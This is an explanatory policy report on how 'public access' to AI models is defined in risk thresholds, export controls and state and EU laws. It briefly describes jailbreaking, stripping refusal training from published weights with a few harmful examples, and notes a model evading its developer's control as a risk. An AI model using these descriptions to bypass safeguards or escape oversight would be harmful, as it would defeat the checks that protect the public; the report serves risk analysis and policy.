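# What counts as public access when defining AI risk thresholds

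## Why a risk threshold needs a definition of access

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of danger at which someone has to act. For example, a company may have to add protections or withhold a model, a regulator may have to intervene, or an exporter may need a licence. Many of these dangers involve people misusing a model, such as to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A threshold for misuse therefore depends on an assumption, stated or not, about who can use the model. Laws, company policies and forecasting questions describe this access with phrases like "publicly available" or "widely available", but the meaning of these phrases varies from one document to another.

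### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Beam, the model described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), has 501.3 billion weights.

A developer can let outsiders use a model in two main ways. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and let users send requests over the internet, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. A hosted model is in general availability if anyone in a supported country can sign up. Under trusted access, the developer first vets the people or organisations that want to use it.

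Developers have much more control over a model they host than over one whose weights they publish. A host can log and limit requests, block accounts or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at publication of the weights, because after that anyone can copy, alter and redistribute the model where the developer can't see it, and nobody can recall it.

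Safeguards are measures that limit what a model does for its users: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. Users sometimes get around safeguards by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts designed to evade them. If the weights are published, users don't need to jailbreak the model. Anyone who runs it can leave out the filters and monitoring, so only the refusal training remains. A small number of harmful training examples can undo that training, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Refusal training is often weak to begin with. When Reflection gave thirteen open-weight models 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% of them, and ten of the others refused at most 35.9%.

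Large developers now publish safety frameworks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as protocols typically built from if-then commitments. Each commitment sets a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability, and a duty that applies if a model crosses it. Zhang explains that crossing a lower threshold may require the company to admit only verified users, while crossing a high one may rule out public release, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos model because of its hacking skills.

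A capability test measures what a model can do when an evaluator uses it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that this is an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on the attackers, their targets and the path between them. Among the factors such a test leaves out, access is the one the developer controls most directly.

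### Access as trigger and as baseline

Who can access a model matters to a risk threshold at two points, and people who argue about "public access" often consider only one.

The first reason is that access affects when a model crosses a threshold. The same ability is more dangerous when more people can use it, so Tse and colleagues want a model with published weights to cross the threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. They distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the developer itself. A host can choose which of these to admit, but publishing the weights makes the model available to all four at once. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages: first to vetted security partners, then more widely and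 through an API, and finally as published weights. More people could use the model at each stage, whatever its test scores.

Access also matters for the baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge that people are assumed to have already. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that baseline. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses the image of a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI supplies a few of the missing ones. The number already in place depends on what the actor could have got elsewhere, including from other AI models.

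Moving the baseline can reverse a verdict. One of Reflection's tests consisted of 100 questions on practical laboratory work with human pathogens. Beam answered 61% of them exactly right, the best result among the thirteen open-weight models. The biosecurity group SecureBio reports that a score of 31% already beats the median expert, so against human specialists Beam looks formidable. Against GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, its lead was 0.3 percentage points. Reflection works with the second comparison. It rates Beam's effect as "Limited", which means no material expansion of the threat relative to comparable open-weight models, and its small trial with 20 participants posed the question in the same way: does Beam help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 does? (The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant answer.)

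This is a defensible way to judge one release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. Zhang raises the more basic difficulty that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which evaluators often struggle to establish. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the baseline should include a rival model that is nominally public.

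### Availability and access

Early attempts to get beyond "open versus closed" sorted models by how they were released. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Brammer (2023) described seven levels of increasing access. At Level 0 the model is fully closed, and at Level 1 the developer publishes a paper about it. At Level 2 outsiders can query the model through an API, and at Level 3 they can look more closely at its components while the developer still hosts it. At Level 4 they can download the model through an application or account, at Level 5 they can download it without either, and at Level 6 every component is free to download.

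The gradient improved on a two-way split, though Brammer calls it "necessarily reductive", and events had already shown that a model's official level of access can differ from who actually has it. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case. A week after Meta began taking requests, the weights were circulating online, although the official form of release had not changed.

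The levels describe what a developer has done with the files, not whether a particular person can use them. Irene Solaiman, whose earlier work Brammer had drawn on, later addressed that gap. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability, which is whether a model or part of it has been released, from access, which is whether people can in practice use what is available. It breaks access down along three axes.

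The first is resourcing, the hardware and money needed to run a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but running it at reduced precision took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. At full precision, the chips cost about $300,000. Almost nobody who could download the model could run it at home. But outside companies hosted it and charged about $5 for every million tokens (word fragments) sent in and $16 for every million it generated, so an ordinary person could afford to use the same weights that way. These prices are from early 2025 and will have changed since, which is a reason not to treat access as fixed on the day of release.

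The second axis, technical usability, covers skill and software. A chat page lets people with no technical background, including malicious users, use a model that a programmer would otherwise have to set up. Solaiman and colleagues also include limits by age and country on this axis. The third axis, utility, is whether the model is useful to a particular person once it is running. Llama 3.1 officially covered eight languages, while DeepSeek v3 covered dozens, including Amharic. An Amharic speaker could therefore expect DeepSeek v3 to be more useful, even if the two models scored similarly on English tests.

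Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing models, told the US government in 2024 that a managed API with plenty of computing power can make a model available to far more people than a download does, whether or not the weights are public. Yet an API is nearer the closed end of the scale from closed to open access.

For misuse, the relevant sense of access is narrower still. It is whether a given person can in practice get a given *capability* from a model and use it. If a model refuses all of someone's questions about pathogens and they cannot get around the refusals, they have access to the model but not to that capability. Someone can also have access to a capability without being able to run the model themselves. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest published models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying these models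 takes substantial computing power. They also warn that a professional team can remove the safeguards and re-release the result for ordinary users to run. For a model of Beam's size, these two claims are consistent only if somebody hosts the modified version cheaply or trains a smaller model to imitate it. Whether anyone does so depends on what happens after release, so a label assigned on release day cannot settle it.

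### A simple model of added misuse

A little arithmetic shows how these pieces combine. Divide the people who would attempt some harmful act into groups by skill. For each group, multiply the number of people by the share who can get the capability, and multiply that by the rise in their chance of success. Then add up the groups:

added successes = Σ *N* × *a* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *N* is the number of would-be attackers in a group, and *a* is the share of them with access to the model. An attacker's chance of success is *p*₀ with what they already have and *p*₁ with the model. The numbers in the following example are invented.

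| Group | Would-be attackers | Share with access | Chance of success, without and with the model | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 90% | 0.1%, 0.2% | 0.9 |
| Trained people | 10 | 50% | 10%, 20% | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 1.4 |

The model doubles everyone's chances, but novices contribute more of the added harm because there are so many of them. Novices here are people with little or no experience of the task, though every framework draws that line differently. Suppose the developer adds a gate, such as an identity check, that cuts novices' access from 90% to 10%. Their contribution drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and the total drops from 1.4 to 0.6. The gate removes more than half of the added misuse but does nothing about the ten trained people, who now account for five sixths of what is left. Under a policy written with only novices in mind, the gate would look almost completely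 successful, because only the drop from 0.9 to 0.1 would count.

An incorrect baseline can also distort this calculation. In the ungated case, for example, another developer may already have published a model that helps novices just as much but costs so much to run that only 10% of them can use it. If those 100 people are among the 900 who can use the new model, the new model adds something for the other 800, and the novices' figure is 0.8. An assessor who assumes that all novices already have the earlier model's help because it is public will put the figure at zero, an error that comes entirely from counting availability as access.

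Published risk models have a similar structure. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) estimates the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. It uses three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others. With a future AI that coaches its user through the laboratory work and planning, the estimated share able to make a virus in a laboratory rises from 20% to 40% in the first group, from 1% to 11% in the second, and from 0.1% to 1% in the third. Before accounting for intent or policing, that adds 30,000 capable people in the first group and about 2 million in the second. With the remaining factors included, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is very wide,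 from 0.15% to 13%, and the six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Righetti estimates the risk before any mitigation, so in effect he assumes that everyone has the AI. That is reasonable for a worst case, but his table has no column for the share of each group that can get the AI, which is the one quantity that a gate, a price or a hardware requirement would change.

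Murray and colleagues, working on cyberattacks, multiply four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. In their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), estimators start with a named attacker's success rate without a language model and then estimate the rate with one. The difference between the two rates is *p*₁ − *p*₀ above. The simple model is crude by comparison, because it treats every success as equally harmful and takes the number of people trying as given, whereas Righetti assumes that capable AI would double the rate of attempts among the bachelors. Its division into groups is easier to defend. Murray and colleagues found added risk from current AI in seven of their nine scenarios, but AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones or the other way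 round, so an analyst cannot choose one group in advance to represent the rest.

The model also provides a test for any definition of public access. The classification under a good definition changes when one of four quantities changes, and only then: how many people would try, what share of them can get the capability, how well they would do without it, and how well they would do with it. If a company starts selling cheap, unfiltered use of an AI model whose weights have been public for a year, the share with access jumps, and the classification must reflect that even though nobody has released anything new. If a developer puts a sign-up form in front of a file that anyone can still copy from a dozen other sites, only the form of the release has changed, so the classification should stay the same.

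## Published weights in export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The main American controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Most software and technical information falls outside the EAR once it is public. The meaning of "published" can therefore determine whether the EAR applies to an AI model whose weights anyone can download.

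The exemption exists partly because a licence lets a government choose who receives something, which is pointless if the recipient can already download it. The exemption also protects ordinary science, since a researcher might otherwise need a licence to give a talk to foreign colleagues. Free speech is another reason for it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that encryption source code could be protected speech, although the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to a rehearing, which never took place.

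### The test for "published"

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), currently defines unclassified technology or software as published once it has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include subscriptions available to anyone who wants one, libraries open to the public, unlimited distribution at an open conference, and posting on a public website. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's editors also counts if the sender intends it to become public on acceptance.

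To count as published, material must be available to the public, and those who get it must be free to pass it on. An earlier version of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software*, covered books, periodicals and electronic media only if they were free or cost no more than reproduction and distribution. Under the present text, a subscription can cost any amount, provided anyone may buy it. The equipment and skill needed to use the material are not part of the test either. Apart from the redistribution condition, then, the test measures what this report calls availability.

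The EAR still control two kinds of public file: encryption software that does not meet certain conditions, and computer files ready to be fed into a machine that makes a gun or its frame. According to the control list, parts of which appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the government controls encryption software "because of its functional capacity", regardless of its value as information. The same could be said of model weights, since people download them to run them and hardly anyone reads them to learn something. Exempting published weights is therefore a policy choice, and the EAR already contain precedents for controlling them instead.

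Encryption law also has a definition that comes closer to access. Mass-market encryption products are exempt from the strictest encryption controls but remain under the EAR in a lighter category. To qualify, software must be "generally available to the public". An older text, reproduced by the legal database Casemine, defines this as software that shops sell from stock without restriction, over the counter, by post or by telephone, and that users can install without substantial help from the supplier. The modern encryption version also covers electronic sales and requires that users cannot easily change the cryptography.

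The two tests would classify AI models very differently. Llama 3.1 405B was free to download, but it needed expensive hardware and few people could have installed it without help. Anyone with a bank card can use a paid chatbot within minutes, even though the company has not published the weights. The mass-market test at least depends on whether an ordinary customer can get the product working. It would still need rewriting for AI, because users of a hosted model install nothing and never receive the weights.

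### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the bureau created the first American export control aimed specifically at AI model weights, listed under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Companies needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories qualified for an exception if they met security conditions and were not operating in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Most other applicants faced a presumption of denial.

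The entry began with a fixed threshold, covering models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. The Bureau of Industry and Security derives the count for a simple network as follows. Running one piece of training data, such as a token, forward through the model takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to calculate how each weight should change takes four more per weight. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* pieces of data therefore takes 6 × *N* × *D* operations. For one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Operations used in later training, such as fine-tuning, also counted.

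Published weights were exempt regardless of how much computing was used to train them. Closed models had a second threshold, which depended on what had been published. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than would be needed to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published methods. Models were compared on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The threshold could rise as better models were published, but it was not meant to fall when training methods became more efficient.

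A separate rule dealt with private models built on published ones. These stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the floating line, whichever was higher. (The bureau's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter of the fixed line.)

Suppose the most advanced published model, a hypothetical model P, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and the best published methods would need as many to match it. The floating line is then 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer may use at most 7.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations to derive a private model from P.

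| Model | Total training operations | Licence needed to export the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| P, published | 3 × 10²⁶ | No, because it is published |
| A, closed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No, because it is below the floating line |
| B, closed | 4.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| C, private: P plus 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | No, because the addition is small enough |
| D, private: P plus 9 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Before anyone published a model as good as P, A's weights would have needed a licence, since 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above the fixed line. If B's developer now posts B online, B's own weights are no longer controlled. If B also becomes the model that others have to match, and matching it takes 4.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the floating line rises to that figure and D becomes exempt too, so one company's decision to publish would change the export status of its rivals' models.

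Publication also mattered when one model trained on another's output. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single AI model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. For example, a small closed model might need only 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on text generated by B while B was still closed. Adding B's training would bring the total to at least 5.4 × 10²⁶, so the small model's weights would need a licence. If the text came from P instead, P's training wouldn't count, and the small model would probably stay below the fixed threshold.

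The bureau justified the floating line by arguing that an adversary has "no incentive to divert" a closed model when a stronger one is free to download. This marginal-risk argument is sensible, but it is about capability, and the regulatory text compared amounts of training compute. The bureau observed that developers of closed models had secret methods that got more capability out of the same computing power. A developer using them could build a closed model better than anything published and still stay under the floating line. The gap between such a model and the best published one could widen, because the line did not fall as methods improved.

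The choice of benchmarks created another problem, because an average over general tests doesn't show how capable a model is in one field. A closed model with extensive training in virology could score lower than P and fall below the line even if it were much more useful for making a pathogen than any published model. An attacker would then have a strong incentive to steal it.

The bureau wanted to control where model weights were stored, and its rule placed no new restrictions on using hosted models through apps and APIs. This fits the concern about theft, because someone who copies the weights can remove the safeguards and keep the model indefinitely. It also means that 4E091 did not measure how many people could use a model's capabilities.

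### What applies now

Companies never had to comply with the model-weight control. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the whole AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The official in charge told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the text stayed in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, whether the May press release was legally a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

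An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the 2025 framework, including 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The control list therefore no longer has an entry for the weights of advanced AI models, but the general test for "published" remains in force.

The new rule targets remote users of American chips. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power, at one data centre or a linked group. The strictest chip controls can begin at 4,800 units per chip, so the threshold equals 2,500 chips at that level, or fewer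 if they are more powerful. The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on shipment. The rule covers chips and servers and doesn't make an ordinary user's request to a chatbot an export.

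The government had come close to treating such requests that way five months earlier. On 12 June 2026 Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A foreign customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, so the directive in effect treated use of the model as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises companies to consider whether they need nationality checks. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after weeks of negotiation, according to a headline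 on the news aggregator Feedbagel.

The episode shows that whether a model counts as "published" depends little on how many people use it. The general public could use Fable 5, but the exemption did not cover it because Anthropic had not released the weights. If Anthropic had posted the weights online without restrictions, they would have fallen outside the EAR, and Commerce could not have used those regulations to demand a licence.

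Congress has considered making remote use a separate ground for control. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let Commerce regulate access over a network to items on its control list, much as it regulates their export. The bill responded to concern about Chinese companies renting American chips in the cloud. Because 4E091, the entry for model weights, is no longer on the list, the bill would apply more readily to rented chips than to chatbots, unless Commerce put model weights back on the list.

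### China's draft of October 2026

China has proposed controls that also exempt public technology and hosted use. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries published a draft adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of banned or restricted technology exports. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It could also restrict exports of models that have at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights) or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

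AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, websites, apps and software services. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model on servers in China, but might need a licence to install the same model in a foreign data centre. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports the same exemption and says one aim of the controls is to prevent the misuse of AI to generate malicious code. Public comments closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

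The size test would sort models differently from the American compute test. The invented model A, with 1 trillion weights and 1.2 × 10²⁶ training operations, crosses the fixed American threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has only half the 2 trillion weights needed to meet the Chinese size test. By the simple formula, a model with 2 trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, but it meets the Chinese test however little training it has had. Size is easier to check than training history, but it is an odd guide to misuse by ordinary people because the largest models are also the hardest to run.

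The Chinese draft seems to treat past and future publication differently. Material that is already public is exempt, but AsiaOne also reports simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology. If publishing a new model counts as an export, a Chinese developer may need permission before posting a restricted model's weights. Under 4E091, publishing the weights removed them from control. Whether the Chinese rule differs on this point will depend on the final text.

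### Three hard cases

Many developers make people fill in a form and accept a licence before downloading weights. If everyone who submits the form gets the file, the weights are available to the public, much like a publication that anyone can subscribe to. They are not publicly available if the developer approves applicants one by one, as Meta did with LLaMA in 2023.

Freedom to redistribute is harder to judge. A licence that forbids users to share the weights seems to be the kind of restriction that § 734.7 rules out. The regulation has no rule specific to AI weights for a licence that allows sharing only if the recipient accepts the same terms. The older encryption text is clearer about public source code, which could qualify for its licence exception even if the author charged a fee on commercial products made with it.

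Suppose two developers post equally capable models behind identical forms that grant access automatically, but only one developer permits redistribution. An attacker can get either model within minutes, yet only the one that can be redistributed may count as published. This legal difference would reflect a difference in access only if users obeyed the ban on sharing, and an attacker has little reason to.

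It is unclear whether leaked weights, such as the LLaMA weights that spread online without Meta's permission, count as published. Section 734.7 includes posting on public websites and doesn't specify that the owner must do the posting, so a literal reading could cover a leak. However, the owner's licence still forbids people to pass the file on, so one could argue that restrictions on dissemination remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted criminals who have stolen weights among the possible users of a *closed* model, so it evidently did not think that theft alone amounts to publication. But a private theft is very different from a file that anyone can download.

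If leaked weights count as published, a thief can end the government's control over a file by leaking it. Under 4E091, a leak of a sufficiently advanced model would also have raised the floating threshold and released weaker closed models from control. If leaked weights don't count, the law still restricts a file that is widely available. This second reading is worse for measuring risk, because a larger share of attackers gains access as the leak spreads, whether or not the owner agreed. But deterring theft is a good reason to keep the legal control in place, so one definition can't serve both purposes well.

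Weights count as published from the day they go online, even if they are too large for most people to run, because the test does not depend on hardware. This overstates access for a lone attacker with a laptop, at least until a hosting company offers the model cheaply, but it is about right for a foreign government with a data centre, the sort of user export controls are mostly aimed at.

The floating line made the error worse. Suppose the published model, P, is enormous, and a smaller closed model, A, performs slightly less well but runs on a single machine. Publishing P would have lifted the export controls on A's weights, on the theory that nobody would bother to steal A. But a poorly funded group that can't run P would gain a lot from A. The bureau's argument works only if everyone who can download the stronger model can also use it.

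### Whether publication should end the control

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave practical reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best published models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought publication let small research groups study safety and build defences, small companies develop products such as translation apps, and governments examine the risks for themselves. The bureau concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks. That judgement depended on how capable published models were, so it could change as they improved.

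The objection is that the exemption removes the control where spread is widest. Under 4E091, sending B's weights to one research institute in a country outside the allied group would have required a licence, which the government would presumably have refused. No licence would have been needed to post the weights publicly, even though criminal groups could then download them. The bureau justified strict licensing by warning that a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights could have permanent access to the model's full capabilities, and that further spread would be difficult to prevent after even one diversion. This makes the exemption harder to defend, because publication deliberately gives anyone permanent access and lets the weights spread further.

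The futility argument is a good reason not to require licences for files that are already everywhere, but it is no reason to let a developer publish them in the first place, when the government could still stop it. The government could enforce a licence requirement for first publication because it would be dealing with a known company with an address. But the requirement would delay research, probably lead to a court fight over free speech, and sacrifice the benefits that the bureau listed. It would also do nothing about models that developers in other countries publish.

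Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce risk after weights are published if they act at the right chokepoints. The November 2026 rule illustrates one possible chokepoint. It can make it harder for a Chinese company to rent enough American chips to run a published model on a large scale, although it cannot stop the company from downloading the model. In the simple model of added misuse, this lowers the share of large users with access, even though availability hasn't changed. The rule doesn't affect a lone attacker who sends a few hundred requests to an ordinary hosting service, because that uses far too little computing power.

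## Deployment, market release and user numbers in AI laws

Publishing a model's weights can free them from American export controls, but in laws that regulate AI developers directly, release usually triggers duties. Most of these laws impose duties once the first person outside the developer gets access to the model, whether by download or through a hosted service. A few count users instead, so a duty may begin only when a model has thousands or millions of them.

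### The first outside user

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law's text, listed in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying such a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying" or combination with other software. Before or when deploying a model, the developer must publish a transparency report that covers the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

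One paying customer is enough to trigger the report, whether that customer downloads the weights or sends requests to an API. A developer does not deploy a model by sharing it with a third party mainly for development or evaluation. An outside laboratory can therefore test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities without triggering the report.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to the everyday idea of public access. One of its duties lasted as long as a model was available for "commercial, public, or foreseeably public use", according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex's summary. The word "foreseeably" might have covered a restricted release that was likely to leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

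New York and Illinois adopted SB 53's definition almost word for word. The amended text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same wording and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and it widens the exception slightly. The exception in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also covers sharing a model mainly for "researching" it, which appears to mean research on the model, not research with it. On that reading, the exception would cover sharing a model with a university that studies how it answers chemistry questions, but not with a chemistry department that uses it to plan experiments.

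State borders make little difference to who must comply. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which in practice means every major developer. The lack of a definition of "third party" could matter more, because a developer that opened a model to tens of thousands of people at its parent company could argue that no third party had received it.

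### Staff-only use

New York originally defined deployment more broadly. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating models. It also banned any deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore have broken the law by letting its own staff use a dangerous model for ordinary work such as accounting. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The amendment dropped the ban and the reference to a developer's own use.

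All three states now deal with staff-only use through separate duties. In California, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York and Illinois have similar rules. From 2027 they also forbid large developers to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. New York's statement lists the company's owners, offices and contacts, which helps a regulator find the developer, but it doesn't cover the model's dangers.

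Treating staff-only use separately makes sense for misuse, because only the company's own employees have access and the number of would-be attackers should be very small. Contractors are harder to classify. A model that evades its developer's control can still do harm without any outside user, and the internal-use duties are partly meant to address that risk.

A developer whose model weights are stolen has not made them available to anyone, so the theft does not count as deployment, even though a criminal group may now have the model. Under all three laws, theft of the weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's original text also covered a theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That rule was better for tracking misuse, because a thief gains access to the model as soon as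 they have the weights, whether or not anyone is later hurt.

### What the state laws treat as already public

The three state laws also exclude a risk from "catastrophic risk" if it comes from information that the public can already get elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". The other source can't be a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A developer therefore can't claim the exclusion because a rival's open-weight model already gives the same instructions. This stops each model's release from widening the exclusion for the next.

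The exclusion is less clear about information that is public but hard to use. Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered across forty journal articles, and a model combines them into a single protocol and corrects the mistakes. Every fact was public, but a novice could not have produced the protocol. A court would have to decide whether the articles contain the information in a "substantially similar form". If it held that they do, it would wrongly treat published information as information a novice could use.

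### Placing a model on the European market

The European Union's AI Act takes its terms from product law. *Article 3* defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. A developer can therefore place a given model on the market only once, and growth from one customer to fifty million does not count as a new placing.

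Like "deploy", the term covers both published weights and hosted models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into apps, and the law firm Freshfields also lists a physical copy among the Commission's examples.

The Commission differs from the American states on staff-only use. It considers a model to have been placed on the market also when its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The rules would therefore cover a company that screens job applicants with its own unreleased model, but not one that only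 runs experiments on the model. It is less clear whether they would cover a company that uses the model to write code for its public chatbot. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ training operations, or of learning that it will. This duty does not depend on release, so it can apply while the model is still in training and nobody outside the company has used it.

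### Government access before trusted partners

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also covers models before their public release. It invites developers to give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified process for testing their hacking abilities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Developers then release the model to a limited group of partners chosen in collaboration with the government, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

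JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* misstates the trigger by describing the 30 days as running before release "to the public". Suppose a company gives a model to fifty banks and power companies on 1 March and opens it to everyone on 1 June. The government would get access in February under the order's wording, but not until May under JURIST's version, when the fifty firms would already have been using the model for two months.

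The order is voluntary, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it disclaims any intent to create a licensing or preclearance regime. Its wording is also awkward to apply if a company goes straight to general availability, because there is then no partner release to count back from.

### Laws that count users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the Commission uses to decide whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. Designation brings extra duties, including adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes this once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

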